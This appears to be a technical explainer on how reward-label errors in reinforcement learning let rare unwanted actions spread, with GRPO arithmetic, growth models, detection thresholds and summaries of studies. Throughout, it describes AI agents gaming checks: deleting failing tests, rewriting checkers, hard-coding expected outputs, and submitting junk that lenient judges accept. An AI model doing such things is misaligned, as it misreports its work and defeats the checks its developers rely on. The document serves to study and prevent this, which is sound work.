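# Checking reward labels so that training does not reinforce rare unwanted actions

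## How an unwanted action comes to be rewarded

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a first stage of training on text, and much of the models' recent skill at mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools comes from it. Nobody has to write out the right behaviour in advance, so what the model learns depends on the scores. If an attempt that contains a blunder or a trick gets a high score, training makes the blunder or trick more likely, along with everything else in that attempt.

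The policy is the model under training, seen as a set of probabilities over what it does next. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, with all its steps. The grader is the person, program or other model that assigns the score (many papers write "verifier"). The reward label is the score that a rollout gets, or the preference that a person expresses between two rollouts. An unwanted action is anything the model does that its trainers would reject if they saw and understood it.

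### One step of training

In a hypothetical example, developers train a coding agent, a language model that can read a software project, edit its files and run commands. Each task is to repair a bug. Each project comes with tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should, and at least one test fails at the start because of the bug. When the agent has finished, the grader runs whatever tests it finds in the project and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The developers use 10,000 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or 160,000 rollouts in all. In 1 rollout in 1,000, or about 160 times, the agent deletes the failing test and receives a reward of 1. Real agents also tamper with tests, as described below.

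A common training method for such an agent is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, set out its arithmetic. The policy produces a group of rollouts on the same task and the grader scores each one. The training program then works out an advantage for every rollout, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

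advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes the policy's choices in a rollout more probable if the rollout's advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose that in one group of 16 rollouts the agent repairs the bug four times, fails eleven times, and once deletes the failing test. The grader gives a 1 to the four repairs and the deletion, and a 0 to the eleven failures. The mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation 0.46, so the deletion and the repairs each have an advantage of about +1.5, and each failure about −0.7. If the grader had given the deletion a 0, its advantage would have been about −0.6 and that of each repair about +1.7. The wrong label therefore makes training reinforce the deletion instead of discouraging it, and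 reinforce the real repairs slightly less.

The effect is larger on a hard task. If all fifteen other rollouts fail, the deletion gets an advantage of about +3.9, the highest value possible in a group of 16 with rewards of 0 and 1. A correct grader would have given sixteen 0s, so every advantage would have been zero and the agent would have learned nothing from the task.

This kind of scoring assigns a single number to the whole rollout. The agent may have opened thirty files, run the tests a dozen times and written several pages of reasoning, and all of it receives the same reward as the deletion.

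### Kinds of grader and kinds of error

One kind of grader is a person who compares two pieces of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked in which clip better things happened. Each answer took three to five seconds. People still could not score the thousands of hours of experience that such training needs, so the team trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict which clip a person would prefer, and then trained the policy on those predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did.

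A learned reward model is thus a copy of the human grader made from a small sample, and it can go wrong where that sample has few examples. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats every such reward as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, which is at best correlated with how useful the model turns out to be.

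Other graders are programs, such as a unit test or an exact match with an answer key. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) distinguishes training against a program from training against a learned judge, which teaches taste. Programs are cheap and need no annotators. They suit tasks with a checkable result. For essays, web pages or advice, developers often use a judging model instead, which is a language model that scores the work against a reference answer or a list of criteria.

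String-matching programs, judging models and test suites all make two kinds of error. A false positive is a reward given to work that should not have earned it, and a false negative is a reward withheld from work that deserved it. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", which is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi report that some judging models have approved a response consisting only of a colon, which is a false positive. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of graders for coding agents, Alibaba's Qwen Team found tests with a typographical error hard-coded as the expected output, which would produce a false negative for a program with the correct spelling. Tests that cover too little produce false positives by letting broken programs through.

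Whether a given reward is a false positive depends on what the trainers wanted. Gupta and Joshi make the point with mathematics: if only the final answer matters, a right answer reached through invalid steps deserves its reward, and if the reasoning is supposed to be valid, the same reward is a false positive. The trainers of the coding agent want the bug repaired and the tests left intact. By that standard all 160 deletions that the grader passed are false positives, even though the grader did exactly what its program specified. (How much harm such errors do depends on whether they fall at random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn.)

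### Accidents, incompetence and intent

An agent can delete the same test by accident, through incompetence, or deliberately. The deletion is accidental if the agent runs a command to clear out temporary files and the command's pattern is so broad that it also matches the test file. It is incompetent if the agent misreads the project, concludes that the test belongs to a feature that no longer exists, and removes it as part of what it has described as a tidy-up. It is deliberate if the agent has failed to fix the bug, writes in its reasoning that the suite will pass without this test, and deletes it for that purpose. "Deliberate" here means that the agent chose the action for its effect on the check, and implies nothing about consciousness.

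A human supervisor would respond to these three agents very differently, but the update can't distinguish between them because it receives only the reward from the grader, and the reward is 1 in every case. Because their idealized mathematical analysis of GRPO holds for any reward of 0 or 1, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. In this way, an agent can learn to repeat an unwanted action that it first took by accident.

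Researchers have watched this happen in small, artificial settings. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games, each with a loophole, built by a team led by Pin-Yu Chen. In one game, a language model answered questions and reported whether its answers were correct, and the reports were audited infrequently. Models falsely claimed success by chance, were rewarded for it, and ended up claiming success whether or not their answers were correct. In another game, a summary's score measured its word overlap with a reference text, so copying the right words was rewarded from the first step and no chance discovery was needed. Because the researchers put the loopholes there, the games don't show how often ordinary training contains one. They do show that when it does, chance discovery is enough for a model to learn to exploit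 it. Habits learned this way can also be harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to small incentives.

Whether an unwanted action was accidental or deliberate affects what training reinforces. A coding agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, and rewarding the action makes both the reasoning and the commands more likely. Rewarding an accidental deletion makes an over-broad clean-up command more likely. Rewarding a deliberate deletion also reinforces the reasoning behind it, in which the agent looks for a way to make the tests pass without repairing anything. Such reasoning could lead to other actions in other projects.

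### Three routes to a wrong reward

A grader can see an unwanted action and still misjudge it. The standard example comes from 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, and is described in OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), rather than in the paper. A robot was supposed to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts on video. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The raters were watching the action itself, but the flat picture gave them too little sense of depth. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make distance easier to estimate. Presumably the robot had no concept of a camera or an audience. Some positions happened to look like a grasp from that angle, so raters preferred them and training moved the arm towards them. The judging model that approves a response consisting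 only of a colon makes the same kind of error, since it sees the whole response and still gives the wrong verdict.

An unwanted action can also be rewarded because the grader's verdict, though accurate, does not cover that action. In the simulated robot experiments, the original scoring rules penalized large torques, meaning violent effort at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Even a perfectly careful rater could therefore never mark a robot down for straining its joints.

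The coding agent that deleted a test is an example of this. The grader runs the tests that remain at the end and correctly reports that they pass. It does not compare them with the original tests, so it does not detect the deletion. A grader that restored the original test files before running them would have given the same rollout a 0. The Qwen Team notes more generally that test-based rewards usually check only the final state of the project, so they can show that a change passes the tests but not how the agent arrived at it. *MiRL* (2026), a study of command-line agents, starts from the same limitation. Its basic reward depends only on whether the tests pass, so it gives no feedback on misbehaviour along the way.

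The Qwen Team ran an automated review of rollouts from one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, and found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of them, about 37 times the rate in the invented example. Those rollouts passed the grader 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all rollouts. Part of the difference is probably because the team had already closed several known loopholes in the training environment. An agent may also tamper more often on tasks it was going to fail anyway, and the figures do not separate the two effects. The review also found that the model fetched a ready-made solution in 4.32% of rollouts, and these passed more often than average, at 72%.

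In the remaining case, an unwanted action is rewarded even though the result is graded correctly. Suppose the agent repairs the bug properly but also deletes an unrelated slow test. The repair gets a reward of 1, and because the advantage applies to the whole rollout, training reinforces the deletion too. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks with satellite and aerial data, identifies this as a source of misleading updates, because a successful rollout with a positive advantage can still contain mistaken turns, which training also reinforces. Some of those turns are useful, since an agent may have to use a tool wrongly to learn its limits, and this makes it harder to decide which turns a grader should mark down.

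In practice the last two routes can look alike, since in both the grader ignores the deletion. One can tell them apart by asking what the reward would have been without the unwanted action. If the first agent had left the failing test in place, its reward would have been 0, so the deletion earned the reward. The second agent would still have received a 1 if it had left the slow test in place, so its deletion made no difference to the reward.

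### Specification gaming

Researchers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" when an agent scores well by satisfying a check without achieving its purpose. The gripper did this, and so does the coding agent when it removes the test it was supposed to make pass. An accidental deletion counts as much as a planned one under this definition, even though both terms sound deliberate. The Qwen Team uses "reward hacking" more narrowly, for cases in which the agent actively exploits a leak or a weakness, and treats errors caused by poor test coverage as ordinary false positives.

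*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the idea. A proxy reward and the true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies that the proxy ranks in one order and the true reward ranks in the opposite order. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic, so the proxy gives a higher score to a robot that cleans the attic alone than to one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen. The paper proves that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, the only pairs that are not hackable are those in which one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. Nearly every usable grader is therefore hackable in this sense, so a developer cannot use the definition to predict whether a particular training run will go wrong.

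*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. This definition covers runs that plainly failed, such as one of Verma's, in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. But suppose training raises the share of bugs that the coding agent really repairs from 40% to 60%, while the agent still deletes a failing test once in every thousand rollouts. Unless the trainers count a deleted test as a catastrophe, the agent has improved, so its behavior doesn't meet this definition of reward hacking, even though all 160 deletions were rewarded.

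## Estimating whether a rare rewarded action will spread

A developer can largely predict whether 160 rewarded deletions will become 16,000 from two measurable quantities. The first is p, the probability that the policy takes the action in a given rollout, which is 0.001 for the coding agent. The second is the reward gap D, the average reward of rollouts with the action minus that of rollouts without it, on the same tasks. If a deletion always passes, and the agent repairs the bug in 20% of its other attempts, then D is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

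The gap can also be zero or negative. It is about 0 for the agent that repairs the bug and also deletes an unrelated slow test, so training does not consistently spread that deletion. The pass rates in the Qwen Team's review do not measure the gap, because they mix different tasks. An agent's pass rate on the tasks where it tampers can be below average even if tampering helps it on every one of them.

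### Growth from a small starting probability

The simplest possible policy takes the action with the same probability, p, on every task. Growth in p is easiest to follow in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and −6.9 when p is 0.1%. A language model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. With two options, the log-odds is the difference between the scores, so it is close to what training adjusts.

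The policy's average reward is the honest average plus pD. A small rise in the log-odds raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and so raises the average reward by p(1 − p)D times as much. Plain policy-gradient training moves the scores in proportion to that slope:

change in log-odds per step = η × p(1 − p) × D

Here η is the step size. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny for a rare action, because few rollouts contain the action and training gets little feedback about it. Natural-gradient training measures a step by how far the probabilities move and not by how far the scores move, which in this two-option case means dividing by p(1 − p):

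change in log-odds per step = η × D

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of training with noisy graders, derives the same kind of equation for an idealized GRPO without grader noise. Probability moves from kinds of answer with below-average reward to kinds with above-average reward, as in the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing variants in a population.

Under the natural gradient, going from 0.1% to 50% takes a log-odds rise of 6.9. If ηD is 0.05, that is about 138 steps. Only 46 of those steps take the action from 0.1% to 1%, and an action that starts out half as common needs just 14 more steps, so rarity gives little protection. Under the plain policy gradient with the same 0.05, the journey takes about 20,000 steps, and the agent spends some 18,000 of them between 0.1% and 1%. An action ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. (The totals depend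 on the step size, which developers would set differently for the two methods.)

Both versions make assumptions that don't hold in real training. They hold D fixed, but D shrinks as the agent gets better at repairing bugs, because the honest average rises. If D is 0.8 at first, it falls to 0.2 once honest attempts succeed 80% of the time. Both versions also assume that the action's probability changes independently, whereas a neural network shares its parameters across tasks, so rewarding a deletion in one project can make deletions more likely in others. Finally, they describe average behaviour. With 256 rollouts per training step, the agent deletes a test only about once every four steps early on, so chance considerably affects early training.

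Finally, the equations leave out the penalty that many developers impose for drifting from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with this penalty and proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of success settles at a value above the starting model's. "Success" here means a reward of 1, whether the agent repaired the bug or deleted the test. The result covers all rewarded answers together, so it does not show which of them will become more common.

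### When a trick is the only success

GRPO's division by the spread of rewards changes how much a single reward counts. If q is the share of a group that receives a 1, the standardized reward in *Goldilocks RL* (2026), a study of task difficulty, gives each success an advantage of

√((1 − q)/q)

When only one of G rollouts succeeds, q is 1/G and the successful rollout's advantage is √(G − 1). This is 3.9 for a group of 16, as in the earlier example, and 7.9 for a group of 64. By comparison, each successful rollout has an advantage of 1 when half the group succeeds and 0.6 when twelve of sixteen do. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a rare action. An action with a probability of 0.1% appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 and 6.2% of groups of 64.

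A group in which half the rollouts succeed has more total positive advantage than a group with only one success, 8 compared with 3.9. But the 8 is split among eight repairs, which may have little in common beyond being repairs. If the only success is a deletion, it receives the whole 3.9.

The worst case is a task with no honest solution, such as one whose test contains a misspelled expected output. Only groups that contain a trick then change the policy, so the agent can learn only whichever trick passes, no matter how often it repeats the task.

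### How often checks have to catch the action

Suppose that a developer reviews rollouts and lowers the reward of any in which a reviewer finds the action. Let g be how much an unnoticed action gains over the honest average, and P how much a caught one loses relative to that average. If reviewers catch a share d of occurrences, the action's reward gap is

D = (1 − d)g − dP

The action shrinks only if D is negative, so d must exceed g/(g + P). The threshold is the same for the natural and plain gradients because they differ in the speed of growth but not its direction. The results below are for a trick that always passes when nobody notices it.

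| Honest success rate | Score when caught | g | P | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | above 20% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | above 80% |
| 20% | −1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | above 40% |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | no rate below 100% is enough |
| 0% | −1 | 1 | 1 | above 50% |

When a caught rollout scores 0, the required detection rate is one minus the honest success rate, so the hardest tasks need the most checking. On a task with no honest solution, an honest attempt also scores 0, so any chance of going undetected raises the agent's expected score.

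Most developers can't review close to 40% of rollouts by hand. If they review 5% and catch every deletion in those rollouts, P has to exceed 0.8 × 0.95/0.05 = 15.2 when the honest success rate is 20%. A caught rollout would then have to score below −15. If reviewers miss one deletion in five, the detection rate drops to 4% and P has to exceed 19.2.

Penalties of that size do not work as intended in standard GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage in a group of 16 rollouts above −3.9, however low the reward. In a group with one caught deletion at −15, three real repairs and twelve failures, the deletion gets an advantage of −3.85, the repairs get +0.47 and the failures get +0.20, so training encourages failed attempts. If the deletion had not been caught, it would have got +1.73. Even with an unlimited penalty, reviewers would have to catch more than about 31% of such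 deletions (1.73/(1.73 + 3.87)) for training to discourage them on average. A developer who wants to rely on rare, heavy penalties has to leave out the division or apply the penalty after it.

### Experiments on the starting probability

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a few examples of cheating before reinforcement learning matter. The task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the checking function, and it returns edited versions of both. It can fill in a correct expression, or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the checker to approve everything. The reward depends on the returned checker. The researchers also computed whether the model solved the original puzzle, but did not use that result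 in the reward.

They trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. They then had those six imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. As is common, they had kept only solutions that passed the returned checker, but 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating. After imitation, all six models still cheated at a rate near zero. During reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 80 to 90% in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It stayed below 20% in the other four, and near zero in Llama-3.1-8B.

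Removing the cheating solutions, a tiny share of the examples, before imitation kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate near zero throughout the same training, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles. Another test fixed the number of imitated solutions at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Llama-3.2-3B, whose cheating rate had stayed below 20% in the main experiment, reached about 80% when 5% of the solutions cheated. Those 100 cheating solutions were fewer than it had trained on in the main experiment, so the share seems to matter more than the count. Higher shares led to cheating sooner in all three small models tested.

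The growth model explains the general pattern but not the result for Llama-3.1-8B, which was given the same examples as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but never started using the trick. Khalifa and colleagues point to differences in capacity, architecture and earlier training. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the habit also spread to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, the share of its passing solutions that an automated monitor judged to be cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it.

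The same study partly tests the detection threshold. Every cheat in this game involves altering a file, so a simple comparison finds all of them. The team cut the reward for a cheating rollout from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Cheating fell below 20% in every case, and larger cuts worked better. By the formula, honest attempts must average more than 0.75 to outweigh a cheat that still earns 0.75. That is demanding, but the 78% reached with clean data shows it is attainable.

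*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests the arithmetic more directly. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a judging model as the only grader. Such judges sometimes accept junk answers like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of junk and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded junk answers of that kind per step, which they call exposure.

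The unmodified model produced junk in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and no junk spread within 300 steps in three control runs. The researchers therefore planted junk at different rates by first training the model to imitate answers that included it. Some kind of junk then spread in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted junk. The first kind to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the kind the judge accepted most often in only 6 and the kind the policy produced most often in only 2. So a list of a judge's weaknesses is a poor guide to what will spread unless the developer also knows how often the policy exploits each one.

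The timing fits the growth equation for the plain policy gradient somewhat better than the one for the natural gradient. The step at which junk took hold was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling the exposure halved the wait. The plain policy gradient implies this kind of scaling. The natural-gradient growth time, ln(1/p) divided by the acceptance advantage, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the observed timing, against 0.84 in absolute value for exposure. With only 14 such events, this difference is not decisive, but rarer junk did take longer to take hold in these runs.

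Each kind of junk that spread had received between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. The coding agent's 160 rewarded deletions fall below that range, but a second pass over the same tasks could bring them into it. The range comes from one small model at one learning rate, so it would be rash to treat 160 as safe.

### Experiments on the reward gap

The same runs show that frequency and acceptance are not enough for a trick to spread if the policy already does nearly as well without it. In one run, the kind of junk with the highest exposure was a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge also accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers, so the gap was only 4 points. The fake message did not spread, while a kind of junk with lower exposure and a wider gap did.

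The average reward that an action must beat also changes during a run. Once one kind of junk fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that junk's acceptance rate, and only something the judge accepts more often can still spread. In six runs, a second kind of junk took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Fixing the first trick may therefore still leave the run open to one that the judge accepts more often.

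Lyu and colleagues also compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the policy trained on hard or easy problems. In 7 pairs, junk spread only in the run with hard problems, and in no pair did it spread only in the run with easy ones. In the early steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and about two thirds of answers to easy ones. A rewarded answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, consistent with the lone-success arithmetic. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, both advantages would be smaller, but the advantage on hard problems would still be about twice that on easy ones.

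In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) controlled the reward gap directly. In their testbed, CHERRL, one judging model scores an answer against a list of criteria, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature. The team trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions), rewarding one feature at a time. They defined the start of hacking as the step when the bonus had clearly made the total reward diverge from the first model's score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

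| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | warm or reassuring tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | warm or reassuring tone | none seen | – |
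| HealthBench | rigid format | none seen | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps, with 1 meaning no association. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers and was the last to spread. The reward gap could explain this, since all the features earned the same bonus but answers with self-praise tended to lose some of it through a lower honest score. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly, especially since the features probably also differed in how common they were at the start. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the two features that never caught on were too rare.

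They then raised the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0, which should make a feature spread roughly three times as fast if growth is simply proportional to the gap. The favoured words on HealthBench did spread faster, but by less than that. The step at which a fifth of high-scoring answers contained them fell from 139 to 80. (GRPO offsets part of the increase because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards, which a larger bonus also raises.) For the rigid format on VerInstruct, the size of the bonus made no visible difference. The format reached the same milestone at step 171 with the small bonus and step 169 with the large one.

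The format probably spread slowly because the model had trouble producing it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of trials and the other features in 95 to 100%. The growth equations assume that the policy can take the action whenever it tries to, which was not true of the format. Where that assumption held, the speeds were close to the worked example. The favoured words went from 20% to 60% of high-scoring answers in 18 to 29 steps, a log-odds rise of 0.06 to 0.10 per step, compared with about 0.004 for the format.

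### Predicting the onset of a whole run

A developer who wants to predict when a rare action will spread, and not just rank the risks, has to account for the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts and how learning on one task affects others. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did this in *SimHack* by fitting a simulator to real training runs. They recorded 325 GRPO runs of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In most runs, the loophole was that the model could write its own test function and pass that. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole.

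SimHack replaces the neural network with a table that stores, for each task, the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it draws a group of rollouts from those probabilities, computes advantages as GRPO would, and adjusts the log-odds. It is similar to the growth model above, but it also uses real runs to estimate how strongly rewarding a behaviour on one task changes behaviour on the others.

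The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted the onset for the larger one under eight training set-ups not used in the fitting. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and real orders of the set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up did worse, at 23.5% and 0.67, because onset varies so much between repeats. One of the eight set-ups, with a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero, presumably because hacking never reached half and both medians defaulted to the last step. Without it, the average error would be about 12.9%. The method also needs earlier runs in which the hacking occurred on the same pool of tasks.

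The recorded runs confirm that the starting rate alone does not determine the onset. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach 50%. The onset tended to come earlier with more rollouts per task, as expected if a rare trick must be sampled before training can reinforce it. It also came earlier when easy tasks were put first than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard tasks grouped at the end, where honest successes are scarce and compete only weakly with the hack. They used the simulator to choose four task orders that delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% relative to four ordinary ones. The models also wrote slightly more correct code before the onset.

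In a second environment, the prompt displayed a few example tests, and passing those was enough for full reward. Most rollouts that passed only the examples contained ordinary faulty programs, and relatively few had the expected answers written directly into the code. Yet hard-coded answers came to dominate training. A faulty program passes only when its particular mistake does not affect the examples, and that mistake is of little use on the next problem, whereas hard-coding works on almost any problem whose examples are visible. A developer who samples rollouts to decide which fault to fix first should therefore record how often each fault occurs, how reliably it passes, and on how many tasks it would work.

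## Which labelling errors do lasting damage

A grader that gets 10% of its rewards wrong may barely slow training or may ruin it, depending on which rewards it gets wrong. Suppose the machine that runs the coding agent's tests sometimes crashes and reports a pass or a failure by chance. These errors are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong reward depends on nothing about the task or the rollout except possibly whether the repair is good. Errors are systematic if that chance also depends on something else, such as the project, the format of an answer or a particular word.

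Some systematic errors give the model nothing to exploit. If a project's tests never run the faulty function, every rollout passes whether or not it repairs the bug, so every advantage is zero. But an agent can delete a failing test in almost any project and get a reward it would otherwise have missed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separate random from systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

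### Random errors and the factor J

The false-positive rate is the chance that the grader rewards a wrong rollout, and the false-negative rate is the chance that it fails a right one. A right rollout therefore earns 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate. The difference between the two averages is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

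J is the reward gap between right and wrong work. Statisticians call it Youden's index, and for a perfect grader it is 1.

Suppose the coding agent repairs 40% of bugs, and the grader passes 15% of the failed repairs and fails 25% of the good ones. J is then 0.6. The average reward is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.39, so a good repair receives 0.36 more than average and a failed one 0.24 less. With a perfect grader, a good repair would receive 0.60 more than average and a failed one 0.40 less. The errors multiply both differences by 0.6 but don't change their signs.

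*Rate or Fate?* puts J into its equation for GRPO. In the simplest version, where w is the share of wrong rollouts on a task and σ the standard deviation of the rewards,

rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. When J is above 0, the wrong share shrinks towards zero and noise affects only the speed. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. When J is 0, the policy only drifts at random. A coin toss has a J of 0, and so does a grader that passes 90% of both good and bad work. When J is below 0, training makes the model worse. A grader that passes 60% of wrong rollouts and 40% of right ones, for example, has a J of −0.2. In GRPO runs on Python tasks with artificial errors, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative.

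The standard deviation σ also depends on the errors, so two graders with the same J can slow training by different amounts. The table gives the average difference in advantage between right and wrong rollouts in a large group.

| Errors | J | 5% of rollouts right | 95% of rollouts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 40% false positives | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 40% false negatives | 0.6 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

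On a hard task, false positives hide the few real successes among many false ones, and on an easy task, false negatives do the same to the few real failures. In the Python runs, the model was failing most of the problems, as in the 5% column, which may be why false positives did more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

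Both noisy runs ended with lower accuracy than the clean one, although the theory predicts the same final accuracy whenever J is positive. The prediction assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, training settles at a point that depends on J, so more steps may not remove the difference. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that combined the penalty with a fixed amount of training. In those experiments, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model.

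### How much noise training tolerates

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate labelling errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older method in which a second network estimates the expected reward. For a randomly chosen share of questions, they reversed the reward of every rollout, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones 1. When they reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. When they reversed them for 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

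At a flip rate of 40%, accuracy levelled off within 150 steps, even though J is 0.2 at that rate, which should make training about five times slower. Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them still teaches the model something. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of room to answer.

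Because a model can reach 70.2% without any check of its answers, most of the climb from 5% to 72.0% is weak evidence about the quality of the labels. Checking the answers correctly added only another 5.6 points, and flipping the labels for 40% of the questions removed 3.8 of those points, or about two thirds. These are peak scores, so the fraction is rough, but it suggests that the noise destroyed much of the labels' benefit.

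Tolerance for labelling errors also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B learned less even from clean rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

It is also unclear whether label noise does more harm when it affects whole questions or single rollouts. Lv and colleagues flipped the labels for whole questions because they expected errors on single rollouts only to slow training. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues found the reverse on programming tasks. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of single rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If all 16 rollouts in a group fail, flipping every label still gives them equal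 rewards, so nothing changes. Flipping one label makes that rollout look like the only success and gives it an advantage of 3.9.

### Wrong answer keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Zhu and Kang started from mathematics problems that earlier researchers had paired with wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a sample of 20, they found that 8 of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original checker had missed equivalent ways of writing the same answer. They checked the collection with GPT-5 Pro, with a second model as judge, and by hand, and removed 16.4% of it. That left 12,769 problems whose answer keys really were wrong.

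Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after GRPO training on these problems than after training on correct answer keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average gap over five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training.

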